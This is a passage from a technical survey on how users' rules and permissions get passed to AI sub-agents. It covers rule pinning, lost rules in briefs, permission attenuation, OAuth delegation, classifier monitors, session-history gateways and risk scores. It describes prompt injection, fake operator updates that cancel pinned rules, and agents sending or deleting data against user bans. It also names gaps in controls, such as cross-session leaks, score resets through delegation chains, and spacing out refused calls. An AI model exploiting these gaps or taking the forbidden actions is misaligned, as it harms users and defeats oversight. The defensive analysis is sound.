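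Pinning reduced violations to 0% in all seven models. The pinned rule takes about 47 tokens, under 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Pinning also didn't make the agents too cautious. In 84 episodes with permitted requests, such as an email to a colleague inside the company, they completed 99%, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full context. Rafique and Bindschaedler's simulations had shown that a harness can keep such text available, and Chen's results show that models then follow it, at least for a single decision.

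Wang and colleagues' agent deleted emails in 13 sessions despite a repeated instruction, which is a reason for caution. Their agent worked for longer, used a different model and had the rule in a user message rather than a protected store. Nobody has yet tested whether the 0% result with pinning would hold over hours of work after a misleading summary.

Chen reports one attack that defeats pinning. A recent message disguised as an operator's update cancels the pinned rules, which raised violations to 17%. Labelling the pinned rule as impossible for any message to override only reduced this to 10%. Both the rule and the false update reach the model as text, and it can't reliably distinguish which has real authority. Chen concludes that changes to pinned rules need to come through a trusted channel outside the context. An honest user who wants to lift the ban on the customer table would also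 need such a channel.

The rule also has to get into the store. Chen's method works only for rules that the harness can quote, so it doesn't cover limits that a user implies but never states. Wang and colleagues tested this step with a small model that reads each user message and adds any rule it finds to a list. The small model caught 90 to 95% of the rules. When they attached the list to the summary, a model choosing between two answers picked the compliant one 93 to 96% of the time, up from about 54%. Because the small model reads only the user's messages, it would miss a rule stated in a project file.

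### Rules in a parent's brief

Chen's tests and the long coding tasks both concern compaction within one agent, not the start of a sub-agent. But in both compaction and starting a sub-agent, a model decides which parts of a longer context to write down. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system for building personal agents, points out that a correct hand-over depends on how well the parent words the task. A parent that concentrates on the task could leave out a rule for the same reason a summariser does.

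But the violation rates for compaction don't carry over directly to delegation. The parent still has the rule in its context when it writes the brief, usually has no tight word limit, and can correct the sub-agent later. However, a brief, unlike a summary, covers only part of the task, and the parent may think a rule is irrelevant to that part. Splitting a task can also hide why an action is a problem. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested this with 80 harmful tasks. A parent that handed them over in small steps refused 5, while a parent that had to describe each task as a whole refused 15.

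*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether rules are lost in briefs. The researchers wrote 600 office tasks in which the user asks the agents to prepare something but reserves the final step. In one, the agents must check pending payments to suppliers and prepare a batch, but must not issue any payment before the user approves. No attacker is involved, and the tools for the forbidden actions are available. The researchers ran the tasks with a single agent, with groups of equal agents, and with trees of one to three levels of supervisors above the workers who use the tools.

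How often the rule was lost depended mostly on which model led the run. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the lead, an agent acted with the rule weakened or missing in 45% of runs with several agents, compared with 1 to 7% for the other four models. In the runs led by Sol, 92% of the losses occurred at the first hand-off, where the lead agent restates the user's request. Across all models, the share was 88%, though the paper's tables seem to give different loss counts for one model.

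In the supervisor trees, the instructions even required every brief to have a heading for the limits the user had set. So a field for boundaries, like the one in the UT Austin slides, doesn't ensure that the brief includes the rule.

In one run, a doctor asked for a draft of a clinical note to sign before it went to the referring physician. In a brief of about 1,700 characters, the lead agent said to mark the note for signature but didn't say not to send it. Three workers then sent it. In another run, a nurse had to review a child's immunisation record before it went to a school. The lead agent correctly passed on the ban on sending the record, but one supervisor below it forwarded an empty message. Both of that supervisor's workers sent the record, while the other branch received the ban and stopped at the draft. Sub-agent C in the repair case could lose the ban in the same way.

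As with compaction, losing a rule didn't always lead to a violation. When Sol filled every role in the supervisor trees, agents took a forbidden action in only 1% of runs. The rate was 25% when Sol led and the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano filled the other roles, compared with about 9% when Nano filled every role. Using a strong model to direct cheaper ones is a natural way to save money, but testing the strong model alone would not reveal this risk.

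Lost rules also can't explain all the violations. With Qwen3.7 Plus in three-level trees, agents took forbidden actions in 33.5% of runs, but the judge found a lost rule in only 1.3%. Either the judge missed many losses or, more likely, many agents received the rule and broke it anyway, which better briefs would not have prevented. The workers' instructions told them to finish their part from start to end and to use all relevant tools, which may have encouraged them to break the rule.

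Xu and colleagues cite a real-world incident from July 2026. A user asked Codex to clean up one project folder, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system, so the incident isn't a confirmed example of a rule lost in a brief.

Pinning could also work for delegation. The harness would insert the ban on the customer table into the contexts of A, B and C when they start, whatever their briefs contain. It would take the ban from the store, so this would work even if compaction had removed the ban from the parent's context before the parent wrote B's brief. Each rule takes only about 47 tokens, so there is little reason to limit it to the sub-agents that seem to need it. None of these studies tested exactly this, but Xu and colleagues tested a similar method. They derived a policy from the user's original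 request, kept it outside the hand-offs and checked every tool call against it. The share of Sol's runs with a lost rule fell from 45% to 1%.

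## Passing on permissions without widening them

An enforcement point can hold a sub-agent to its permissions whatever the model decides, but it needs information about what each agent in the delegation tree is allowed to do. These permissions are usually set by attenuation, which means a sub-agent's scope may be narrower than its parent's but never wider.

### The attenuation rule

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026), an October preprint, states this rule formally and describes a program that enforces it. The program keeps a grant for every agent, which names the agent and the purpose of its work. The grant lists the labels of the data the agent may handle (such as "confidential contract"), the operations it may carry out and the destinations it may send data to. The grant also records how many more layers of delegation are allowed and whether anyone has withdrawn it.

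An agent with grant P can start a sub-agent with grant C only if all five of these conditions hold:

- purpose(C) ≼ purpose(P)
- labels(C) ⊆ labels(P)
- operations(C) ⊆ operations(P)
- destinations(C) ⊆ destinations(P)
- depth(C) < depth(P)

The sign ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The sign ≼ means that the first purpose is the same as the second or a branch of it, so "repair/patch" falls under "repair". Depth must shrink at every step, and an agent whose depth is 0 can't delegate.

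The program also checks every action that moves data. It allows the action only if the agent holds a grant that covers the purpose, operation, data and destination, and nobody has withdrawn that grant or any grant above it in the tree. If C's grant fits inside B's, and B's fits inside the parent's, then C's also fits inside the parent's. The same holds at any depth, so no agent in the tree can do anything the first grant doesn't allow. This guarantee covers only actions that pass through the program, and it depends on the first grant being right. A trusted component outside the model draws up that grant from the user's task.

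In the repair case, the grants might look like this:

| Agent | Purpose | Data | Operations | Destinations | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | repair | code, production logs, staging logs | read, test, write, deploy, send, delegate | user, other agents, staging, production | 2 |
| A | repair/diagnose | code, production logs | read, send | other agents | 0 |
| B | repair/patch | code, staging logs | read, test, write, deploy, send, delegate | other agents, staging, production | 1 |
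| C | repair/patch/check | code, staging logs | read, test, send | other agents, staging | 0 |

Suppose B first requests C with its ready-made definition, which includes the database console. The requested grant contains an operation (running database commands) and a destination (the customer database) that B's own grant lacks. The request fails two of the five conditions, so the program rejects it before C starts. B can ask again without the console, and C then gets the grant in the table. With Zeph's allowlist, C could get the console if a programmer forgot to copy a field. DelegateGuard requires no copying because it looks up B's grant in its own records.

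Like Zeph's allowlist, though, DelegateGuard would not stop B from deploying a script that changes the customer table, because it doesn't read what B deploys.

### How DelegateGuard performed

Tran-Truong and colleagues built five office workflows, such as summarising a contract or reviewing code, and planted malicious instructions in them. Each instruction called for sending data to an outside address, starting a sub-agent with a wider grant, or acting after someone had withdrawn the grant. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 resulting attacks and allowed all 45 legitimate actions paired with them.

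That result mostly shows that the program matches its specification. Every attack was a request for something outside a valid grant, so any correct implementation would have blocked it. A run over 517,401 emails from the Enron archive also produced no errors, but it has the same limitation because the program reads only the labels on the data, not the text.

The researchers then gave the same 45 attacks to two small open models. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of them and Llama-3.2-3B in 44. Both models are far weaker than those in current products, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a current agent would be fooled. DelegateGuard blocked all of the proposed actions, and its blocking doesn't depend on the model.

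In a longer test, agents exchanged free-form messages and could revise a plan after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without DelegateGuard and in 9 with it, and the agents completed all 45 legitimate tasks. All nine leaks were in the code-review workflow, where the agent was allowed to post a comment that outsiders could read. The paper proves that any check that ignores content has this limit, because a harmless comment and one containing a secret can involve the same agent, operation and destination. The paper therefore recommends also checking the content sent to public destinations. In a related test, a content check alone prevented all leaks but also blocked four of five legitimate actions.

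A fixed list of permitted destinations is much simpler than DelegateGuard and prevented leaks equally well. In a set of 26 harder attacks, 18 leaked data without any defence and 3 leaked data with each defence. DelegateGuard did better in ten other cases, in which an agent tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination or keep working after its task had been cancelled. It stopped all ten, while the fixed list stopped none. A fixed list may be enough for a developer who only wants to stop data from reaching outside addresses.

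### The confused deputy

Attenuation comes from capability security, a much older approach to protecting operating systems. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and permits its holder to use it. The blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) suggests that the idea probably goes back to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the best-known argument for capabilities, based on an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files in its own directory, where the company also kept its billing records. When a customer named the billing file, the compiler wrote its debugging output over the records.

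The customer had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer and the company, and no way to indicate which one it was using. A confused deputy is a program tricked this way into using its authority for someone else. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for the statistics file and receive another from the customer for the output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

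An agent that reads an injected instruction in a log is in a similar position, because it may use the user's authority to do what a stranger wants. Tran-Truong and colleagues point out that agents are especially exposed because they receive instructions and data through the same channel, as ordinary text. Capabilities don't prevent an agent from being fooled, but they limit the damage. Delegation can help with this because a harness can start a sub-agent for one piece of work with only the permissions for that piece, whereas the Tymshare compiler served every customer with the same broad permission. An instruction hidden in a production log can't make A deploy anything if A's grant covers only reading and reporting.

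### Recording a chain does not narrow it

Many online services control access with OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user authorise one service to use data held by another. For example, a calendar service might read a user's flights from an airline by presenting a token that the airline accepts as proof of the user's permission. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) specifies how a service can exchange its token for a new one when it needs to call another service for the same user.

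The new token can record a chain of actors. If C calls the staging server, its token can name the user as the person C acts for and C as the current actor. B's name is nested inside C's entry, and the parent's inside B's. The chain shows who handed work to whom, but not what each agent was allowed to do. The standard describes the earlier actors as "informational only" and requires the receiving service to base access decisions only on the current actor and the token's main entries, such as the user and the scope.

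The standard also doesn't require the new token's scope to fit inside the old one's. The requester can name the scope it wants, and the server that issues tokens decides by its own policy. Suppose B exchanges a token for staging and requests one that lets C use the customer database. If the policy allows C's type of agent to use the database, the server can issue the token with an accurate record of the chain from the user to C. That record would help an investigator afterwards, but it wouldn't stop C from using the database. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting scope and lifetime to reduce abuse, but they leave this to whoever runs the server.

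Two drafts would improve the record of who acted. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and validate a chain across several exchanges, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) aims to make different kinds of token describe actors consistently. Both are proposals from individual authors, and neither is a standard. A chain that nobody can falsify is better evidence of who acted, but the last actor in it can still have permissions that are too wide.

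Some other token formats, including macaroons and biscuits, have narrowing built in. The holder can add a restriction, such as "staging only", before passing the token on, but can't remove an existing one. B could therefore narrow its own token for C without contacting the issuing server. Kolhe (2026) explains in *Control the Chain, Secure the System* that B would have to go back to that server to narrow an ordinary OAuth token. Kolhe, who works for the identity company Okta, adds that no major identity provider supported either format natively as of March 2026.

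### Proving what the user allowed

Outside services also need to know that an agent represents the user. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens for this, built on OAuth and a related login standard. The first identifies the user. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The third, the delegation token, contains the user's signed permission for this agent to act on their behalf, with a scope and conditions such as an expiry time. A service that receives all three can check that it is dealing with an AI agent, who the agent acts for, and what that person permitted.

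Users describe limits in ordinary language, which software can't enforce reliably. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the user's words into structured permissions for the user to review and correct. They recommend putting these permissions on resources such as folders and databases, because a program can list resources much more easily than it can define a task like "draft a financial report".

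The ban on altering the customer table suits this approach because the model could translate it into a database permission that denies writes to that table. The database would then enforce the ban against every agent in the tree. It would also block writes from a script that B deploys, a case that attenuation didn't cover, provided the script logs in with the restricted account. Because the translation happens before any delegation, the ban doesn't depend on what the parent writes in B's brief. South and colleagues leave the reliability of such translations to future work, so the user's review is important.

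Standards for agent identity are at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), NCCoE, the cybersecurity centre of the US standards institute NIST, was still asking basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last for one task or be permanent, and how to issue and withdraw its keys. NIST published ten principles that October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

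Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and only minimal, temporary access. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. Stopping a confused deputy takes several of the principles, including least privilege and access decisions that follow fixed rules. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

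### Why a sub-agent can't tell what the user authorised

Other software can use grants and tokens to determine what an agent may do, but the sub-agent's own model has to judge this from its context, which is misleading on this point. A model receives user messages and tool results in separately marked positions, and it treats the user messages as what someone has asked it to do. When a parent starts a sub-agent, the harness puts the parent's instruction in the user message position. As a result, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the sub-agent's tasks "look fully authorized".

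Suppose the parent traces the fault to duplicate customer records and tells B to delete them from the customer table. The parent's context shows that the user banned this and that the deletion was the parent's own idea. B's context doesn't mention the ban, and the instruction looks like a direct request from the user. B could follow its instructions faithfully and still do what the user prohibited. A monitor that reads only B's context would make the same mistake. A more careful model would not solve this, because its context would still lack the ban and the true source of the instruction.

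### Claude Code's checks at hand-off and return

Anthropic responds by checking the task while it is still clear that the parent chose it. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate classifier model makes most of the decisions that would otherwise need the user's approval. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or tool results, which might contain injected instructions. The agent can read files and edit inside the project folder without going through the classifier, but it can't start a sub-agent that way.

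When a parent agent delegates a task, the classifier first compares the task with what the user said, and it can block the hand-off. While the sub-agent works, its actions go through the same checks as the parent's. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, because even a sub-agent given a harmless task may have read an injected instruction. If the classifier finds a problem, the harness still passes the results to the parent but adds a security warning. This final review can keep the parent from trusting a bad result, but it comes too late to stop a deployment the sub-agent has already made.

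In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the classifier. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overreach could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic gives no separate rates for the checks at hand-off and return.

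In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. The same problem would arise at a hand-off, where the classifier has to decide whether "fix the service" covers the task the parent gives B.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives newer figures from a study with 1,053 paid testers. Each session included one approval request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer looking after a live service.

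Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. The miss rates of 17%, 11% and 7% come from different sets of actions, so they don't show steady improvement.

The August post also reports that none of 720 injection attempts in an outside evaluation succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average without auto mode's safeguards, so the result is probably mostly due to the models' own resistance to injection. Anthropic commissioned or ran all these tests on its own product. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which would include B's deployment.

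### Grants that are too narrow

Narrow grants can get in the way of legitimate work, because nobody knows in advance everything a repair will need. For example, A might find that the fault lies in a message queue whose logs its grant doesn't cover. South and colleagues concede that structured permissions are less flexible for open-ended tasks. In one test of DelegateGuard, the researchers left a single necessary operation out of the grants, and the program blocked all 45 legitimate actions. With correct grants it blocked none, but each workflow had only one legitimate destination, known beforehand, and a real repair is less predictable.

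Grants that are too wide cause a different kind of failure, which is harder to notice. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside address to the first grant, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, while every legitimate action still worked. A missing permission causes an error as soon as the agent needs it, so somebody can then fix the grant, but an extra permission may go unnoticed until someone misuses it. Starting with narrow grants is therefore better, as long as sub-agents can ask for more.

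A policy can allow for such requests. South and colleagues describe one that permits some resources, forbids others and leaves everything else for a person to decide. In a delegation tree, a request could go to the parent first. If A asks for the queue's logs and the parent's grant includes them, the software could widen A's grant without involving the user. If C asks for the customer database, which neither B nor the parent can access, the request would go to the user, who knows about the ban. An approval should widen only C's grant, unlike the session-wide approvals in Claude Code.

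People stop reading requests when they get too many, which weakens this reply. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Testers in its study refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST's identity lead, Ryan Galluzzo, also warns about "consent exhaustion". Asking for more permissions is therefore a good safeguard only if few requests reach the user. A's first grant should cover everything a diagnosis is likely to need, including the logs of connected services, but leave out deployment.

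Auto mode handles most refusals without the user. The harness passes the agent the classifier's reason for blocking an action, with an instruction to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to step in. Anthropic says that a wrong refusal usually leads to only one retry, but gives no figures. DelegateGuard's tests don't show how well agents recover from wrong refusals either, because the program never blocked a legitimate action in the multi-turn test.

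### Checking once or at every action

A check at hand-off can compare the whole task with the user's request, and it requires only one decision per sub-agent. But it covers only the task as written. The user authorised "Patch the service and deploy it", so B would pass. The check would miss anything that happens later, such as B writing a deployment script that changes the customer table or reading a file that contains an injected instruction.

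Checking every privileged action allows the actual command to be examined. With fixed rules, this adds almost no delay, since DelegateGuard takes one to two microseconds per decision. A classifier needs a model call each time, so auto mode starts with a fast filter, which flags 8.5% of ordinary actions, and uses careful reasoning only for flagged actions. Wrong refusals also add up over a long task. At a rate of 0.4%, about four of every 1,000 ordinary tool calls would be blocked.

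A check at every action also needs access to the user's limits, or it will treat B's brief as the user's request. DelegateGuard solves this by storing the grant outside the agents' contexts. Xu and colleagues did the same with a policy they derived from the user's original request. The system should therefore set a sub-agent's permissions at the hand-off and enforce them at every action.

*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a stricter version. Before each action, the software looks up the agent's current authority in the organisation's records, which also cover human staff, and issues a single-use credential. The credential would reflect any changes since the hand-off, including a withdrawn permission.

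How much checking a sub-agent needs depends on its permissions. A can only read and report, so checking its task and keeping its permissions narrow covers most of the danger. B can change a service that customers are using, so its deployment needs a further check immediately before it runs. Even that check would cover only the deployment itself, and could miss harm caused by a combination of actions that are each permitted.

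## Carrying forward the record of past actions

Suppose the user in the repair case also lets the agents ask for help on the database vendor's public forum. Sub-agent A reads the production logs and reports the lines around the fault, which contain customers' email addresses. The parent copies those lines into B's brief, and B posts them on the forum with a question. The user allowed both actions, but together they published customer data. Permissions alone can't prevent this. A record of past actions could, but not if every sub-agent starts a new one, because no single record would show both the read and the post.

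*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines a policy as a function that takes the agent, its steps so far, the proposed step and a record shared by all agents, and returns the probability that the step breaks a rule. Ordinary access control, the paper points out, considers only who is acting and what type of action they propose. In the paper's policy against leaks, every data source has a sensitivity level. A message to an outsider scores the highest level read so far in the task, divided by the top of the scale, and every other action scores 0. If the production logs are at level 3 out of 4, B's post scores 0.75, provided the shared record includes A's reading of the logs. If B starts with an empty record, the same post scores 0. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

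### One history for the whole session

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) builds and tests a system with such a record. A gateway outside the model receives every tool call from every agent in a delegation chain and records the types of action the agents have taken in the session and their order. The model can't edit or reset this record.

Whoever sets up the gateway assigns each tool to an action type, such as "read", "write" or "send outside", and lists pairs of types that must not both occur in one session, for example "read" and "send outside". The list can also include longer sequences, because an agent might read a file, write its contents elsewhere and send that copy to a colleague. Each test domain needed only 3 to 9 pairs and at most 8 sequences. A sub-agent inherits all of its parent's prohibited combinations and may receive more, while attenuation narrows its permissions.

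Before each action, the gateway makes six checks and refuses the action if any of them fails:

- Identity: the agent must be a known member of the delegation chain.
- Scope and history: the action must fall within the agent's permissions and remaining budgets, and it must not complete a prohibited combination.
- Context: the action must belong to this task and the current version of the policy, which prevents an agent from reusing an authorisation from another session.
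- Approval: a high-impact action needs a single-use approval for that exact action and its parameters. The gateway calculates impact from how irreversible the action is, how far the damage could spread and how sensitive the data is.
- Evidence: the gateway must be able to record the action in a log that reveals tampering.
- Intent: the action must fit a description of the task that the user fixed before the session began.

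In the forum example, A's reading enters the history as "read". When B tries to post, the gateway finds "read" in the history and blocks the post, even though B has read nothing.

Muruaga proves that this method is sound if, for every outcome the policy forbids, the list of prohibited pairs contains at least one pair of action types that the outcome requires. Under that condition, no sequence of actions that the gateway admits can produce a forbidden outcome.

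The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an admitted sequence produced a forbidden outcome. It must include both types from some pair in X, say a read followed by an outside message. But when the gateway checked the message, the read was already in the history, so the gateway would have blocked the message. The sequence therefore can't have been admitted.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The list must be complete. The proof doesn't help anyone find the pairs that belong on it.
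- The gateway must consider actions one at a time. If A's read and B's post arrive together and the gateway checks both against a history that contains neither, it admits both. A system with parallel sub-agents therefore needs a queue at this point.
- The list must stay fixed during the session.

Some tasks legitimately need a prohibited pair of actions, such as reading a report and emailing it to a client. The task description can exempt that pair before the session starts, and the theorem then covers only the remaining pairs. The exemption weakens protection in the tasks where an agent has the best opportunity to leak something. Task descriptions can't exempt the longer sequences.

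The forbidden pairs also apply in either order. If B posts a harmless question before A has read any logs, the gateway will refuse to let A read them, even though the post can't have leaked anything from them. With a shared history, one agent's early action can therefore stop another agent's ordinary work. A rule that prohibited only a read followed by a post would avoid this problem.

### How well the history blocked attacks

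Muruaga first used InjecAgent, a public set of simulated attacks on agents that use tools. Each case supplies both the earlier tool call and the attacker's call, so the test measures the gateway's decision without depending on a model. The gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. Forgetting a single pair may therefore remove much of the protection, and the system would not report that the pair is missing.

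InjecAgent also has 510 cases in which a single action does the harm. Even with the complete list of past actions, 60.4% of these attacks succeeded, because the harm did not depend on earlier actions. The ban on altering the customer table is a rule about a single action, so it needs a separate check.

Labels can be wrong too. In another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through. The classifier had labelled the two kinds of tool they used, one of them named DataExfiltrationTool, as "write" instead of "send outside". The correct label would have blocked these attacks.

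The tests with live models used AgentDojo, which simulates office work, banking, travel booking and Slack. To represent a model that an attacker fully controls, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, in 609 pairings of a user task with an attack. The gateway stopped every leak, whereas 75 to 100% succeeded without it, depending on the domain and the type of leak. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for attacks that deleted things, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that changed things, such as calendar entries. These reductions came mainly from the intent check. In 14 of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, the attacker's action had the same type as the user's task. In the other four, the list lacked the pair "read" and "delete".

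The gateway also stopped some legitimate work. Across 949 pairings, Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate for user tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. With simulated approval, the loss was 13 points in Slack and close to zero in travel.

Progent, a rival system that uses hand-written rules for each tool, also prevented every attack in a direct comparison on AgentDojo, and its task success was 1.6 points higher on average. So the benchmark doesn't show that a session history works better than careful rules for individual tools. The history should be most useful when a task needs two actions separately but must not combine them, as in the forum example.

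Only one part of the evaluation covers delegation. Muruaga wrote 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight hand-offs, including some where one agent begins a prohibited combination and another tries to complete it. The gateway gave the expected answer in all 99. These scenarios show that the gateway follows its design, but they don't measure how often real parent agents and sub-agents would create such combinations, or how much useful work the gateway would block in a large delegation tree.

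The history ends with the session. In Muruaga's own adversarial tests, the gateway blocked 23 of 24 attack variants and admitted the one that read data in one session and sent it in the next. This documented limit of the design is serious for developers who restart their agents after each piece of work. If every restart opens a new session, an agent can save a file in the first round and send it outside the company in the second. To prevent this, the session would have to last as long as the task.

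### Refusing the combination before the agent starts

Software can also check an agent's tools for dangerous combinations before the agent acts. *Capability matrix*, part of the documentation for Bernstein, a program that starts and supervises command-line agents, describes such a check. In its example, an agent can read files, fetch web pages and comment on GitHub issues. Bernstein refuses by default to start such an agent, because instructions on a malicious web page could lead it to publish a private file. The check needs no record of past actions, but it also rejects agents that would never have used the three tools together.

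Bernstein's *Lethal-trifecta security model* notes that the check can't distinguish a comment on a public issue from one on a private issue, because both use the same tool, and that it can't detect network connections an agent makes outside its declared tools. Delegation adds another problem if the check covers only the new agent's own tools, because a parent that reads files and a sub-agent that posts comments could each pass. The check would have to consider the tools of the whole delegation tree, but most useful trees would then fail it.

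### When one control drops what another needs

A single gateway can keep a single history, but many systems use several controls from different suppliers. One might label data by its source, another decide whether to permit an action, and a third convert the request into the form an outside service expects. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) examines what happens when one of these controls drops or changes a fact that a later one needs. In its example, a control approves a payment to a merchant listed under an alias. A faulty converter then replaces the alias with an attacker's account number and signs the result. The final check finds a permitted operation and a valid signature, so it releases the money.

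One of their theorems gives the general reason for carrying a record forward. If an earlier step removes a fact that a later decision depends on, two situations that call for different decisions can look identical to the later control, which must then either refuse both or risk accepting the dangerous one. This applies directly to B's forum post. If B starts with a new record, a post made after A has read the logs looks the same as a post made when nobody has read anything. The control must either ban all posts or accept the leak, because no analysis of B's record can distinguish the two cases.

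Zheng and Yang propose that each control pass on signed evidence of where the data came from, who authorised the task and what has changed on the way. A final check verifies the whole chain just before the action. A label marking data as sensitive or untrusted can't be dropped before that check unless a trusted component releases that specific value for that specific use.

In 2,560 simulated attacks, some of them in a multi-agent setting, the complete system allowed no harmful action, while the best of six incomplete set-ups allowed harm in 65.6%. The complete system also finished all 700 legitimate tasks and referred all 200 unclear ones for a decision. Switching off only the rule that delegation can't widen permissions let attacks succeed again in 4 of the 128 groups, and switching off the rule on sensitivity labels had an effect of the same size. No language model took part, and all the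 attacks came from 32 templates written by the researchers, Zheng and Yang, who founded the security company ZAST.AI. They therefore call these conformance results, not an estimate of real-world risk.

### Four ways to start a risk score

A list of combinations only catches dangers that somebody foresaw. A risk score is meant to catch the rest by adding up warnings that are individually too weak to justify a refusal. The harness can start a new sub-agent's score at zero, copy the parent's score, pass on a reduced score, or keep one score for the whole delegation tree.

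In the repair case, the parent's score is 0.6, and work pauses at 0.8. The table compares the four methods, assuming that the reduced score is half the parent's and that B starts C before doing anything else.

| Method | Starting scores of A, B and C | A takes one action worth 0.3 | A, B and C each take an action worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0, 0 | A reaches 0.3, no pause | 0.1 each, no pause |
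| Parent's score | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | A reaches 0.9, A pauses | 0.7 each, no pause |
| Half the parent's score | 0.3, 0.3, 0.15 | A reaches 0.6, no pause | 0.4, 0.4 and 0.25, no pause |
| One shared score | 0.6 for the whole tree | The tree reaches 0.9, all pause | The tree reaches 0.8 after two actions, all pause |

Starting each sub-agent's score at zero misses both the single large step and the several small ones. Copying the parent's score catches the large step but misses the small ones, because each agent counts only its own steps. The copy also goes out of date if the parent's score rises later. A shared score catches the large step and the small ones, provided that the software updates it for one action at a time, as with Muruaga's history.

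Giving a sub-agent a lower score than its parent can be reasonable if the score mainly measures the chance that an injected instruction has misled the agent. A sub-agent with an empty context hasn't read the suspicious web page that raised its parent's score. But it works from a brief that the parent wrote, so the injected instruction may still influence it. The case for a lower score is weaker still for a fork, which has the page in its own context.

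Zeph uses a reduced score. Its scoring code adds 2.5 points for an injection that a filter detects with high confidence, 1.5 for a refused tool call and 0.3 for a failed one. At 8 points, the software starts refusing calls that it would normally allow. The model never sees the score, so it can't work out how close it is to that threshold.

A Zeph sub-agent inherits half its parent's score, rounded down to a multiple of 1.5, but only if the parent has at least 2 points. A parent with 2.5 points therefore passes on no points. A parent with 7.9 points is one failed call away from the limit of 8, yet its sub-agent starts at 3 and can have three calls refused in its first turn without reaching the limit. If that sub-agent immediately starts another, the new one gets 1.5, and the next in the chain gets zero. A parent can therefore still delegate work to a sub-agent with a much lower score, and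 a chain of several delegations can reset the score to zero.

### False alarms and how a score should fall

A shared score also accumulates false alarms from every agent that shares it. Zeph issues a warning when an agent makes more than 12 tool calls in three turns or reads more than 24 different files in eight turns. Sub-agent A could easily do both while looking for a fault, and each warning adds 1.5 points. If A, B and C share a score, A's reading could stop B's deployment. The problem grows with the number of sub-agents, since 20 agents doing ordinary work will set off more false alarms than one. Raising the limit for each new agent would not be a good solution, because an agent could then take more risky actions by starting more sub-agents.

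Storing the reasons along with the score would probably help. If the record includes three refused attempts to reach the customer database, the harness can ask the user about a fourth attempt, whichever agent makes it, and let A continue reading logs. The harness could also let a high score block only deployments and other actions that are hard to undo, so that a false alarm would disrupt less work.

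Scores also have to fall over time, or every long task would end in a pause. Zeph multiplies the weight of each warning by 0.85 every turn, which halves it in about 4.3 turns, and drops the warning after eight turns. An agent can therefore stay under the limit of 8 points by spreading out its refused calls. If it has one call refused every turn and no other warnings, its score levels off at about 7.3.

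Zeph also resets the score to zero after an agent has spent 16 consecutive turns at or above the limit. A comment in the code describes this as a rule for agents with no new serious warnings, but the code only counts turns. With the default settings, old warnings disappear after eight turns, so only an agent that keeps causing new ones can stay above the limit for 16. The reset keeps an agent from being stuck forever, but it clears the record of the agents that have caused the most trouble. It would be safer for the user to reset the score after looking at what raised it, and Zeph has a command for this too.

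Measuring the age of warnings in turns causes another problem when several agents share a score. If every agent's turn counts, warnings age four times as fast when four agents work in parallel, and a parent could lower the score by starting sub-agents that do nothing. A shared score would need a common clock, or it should fall only after a review.

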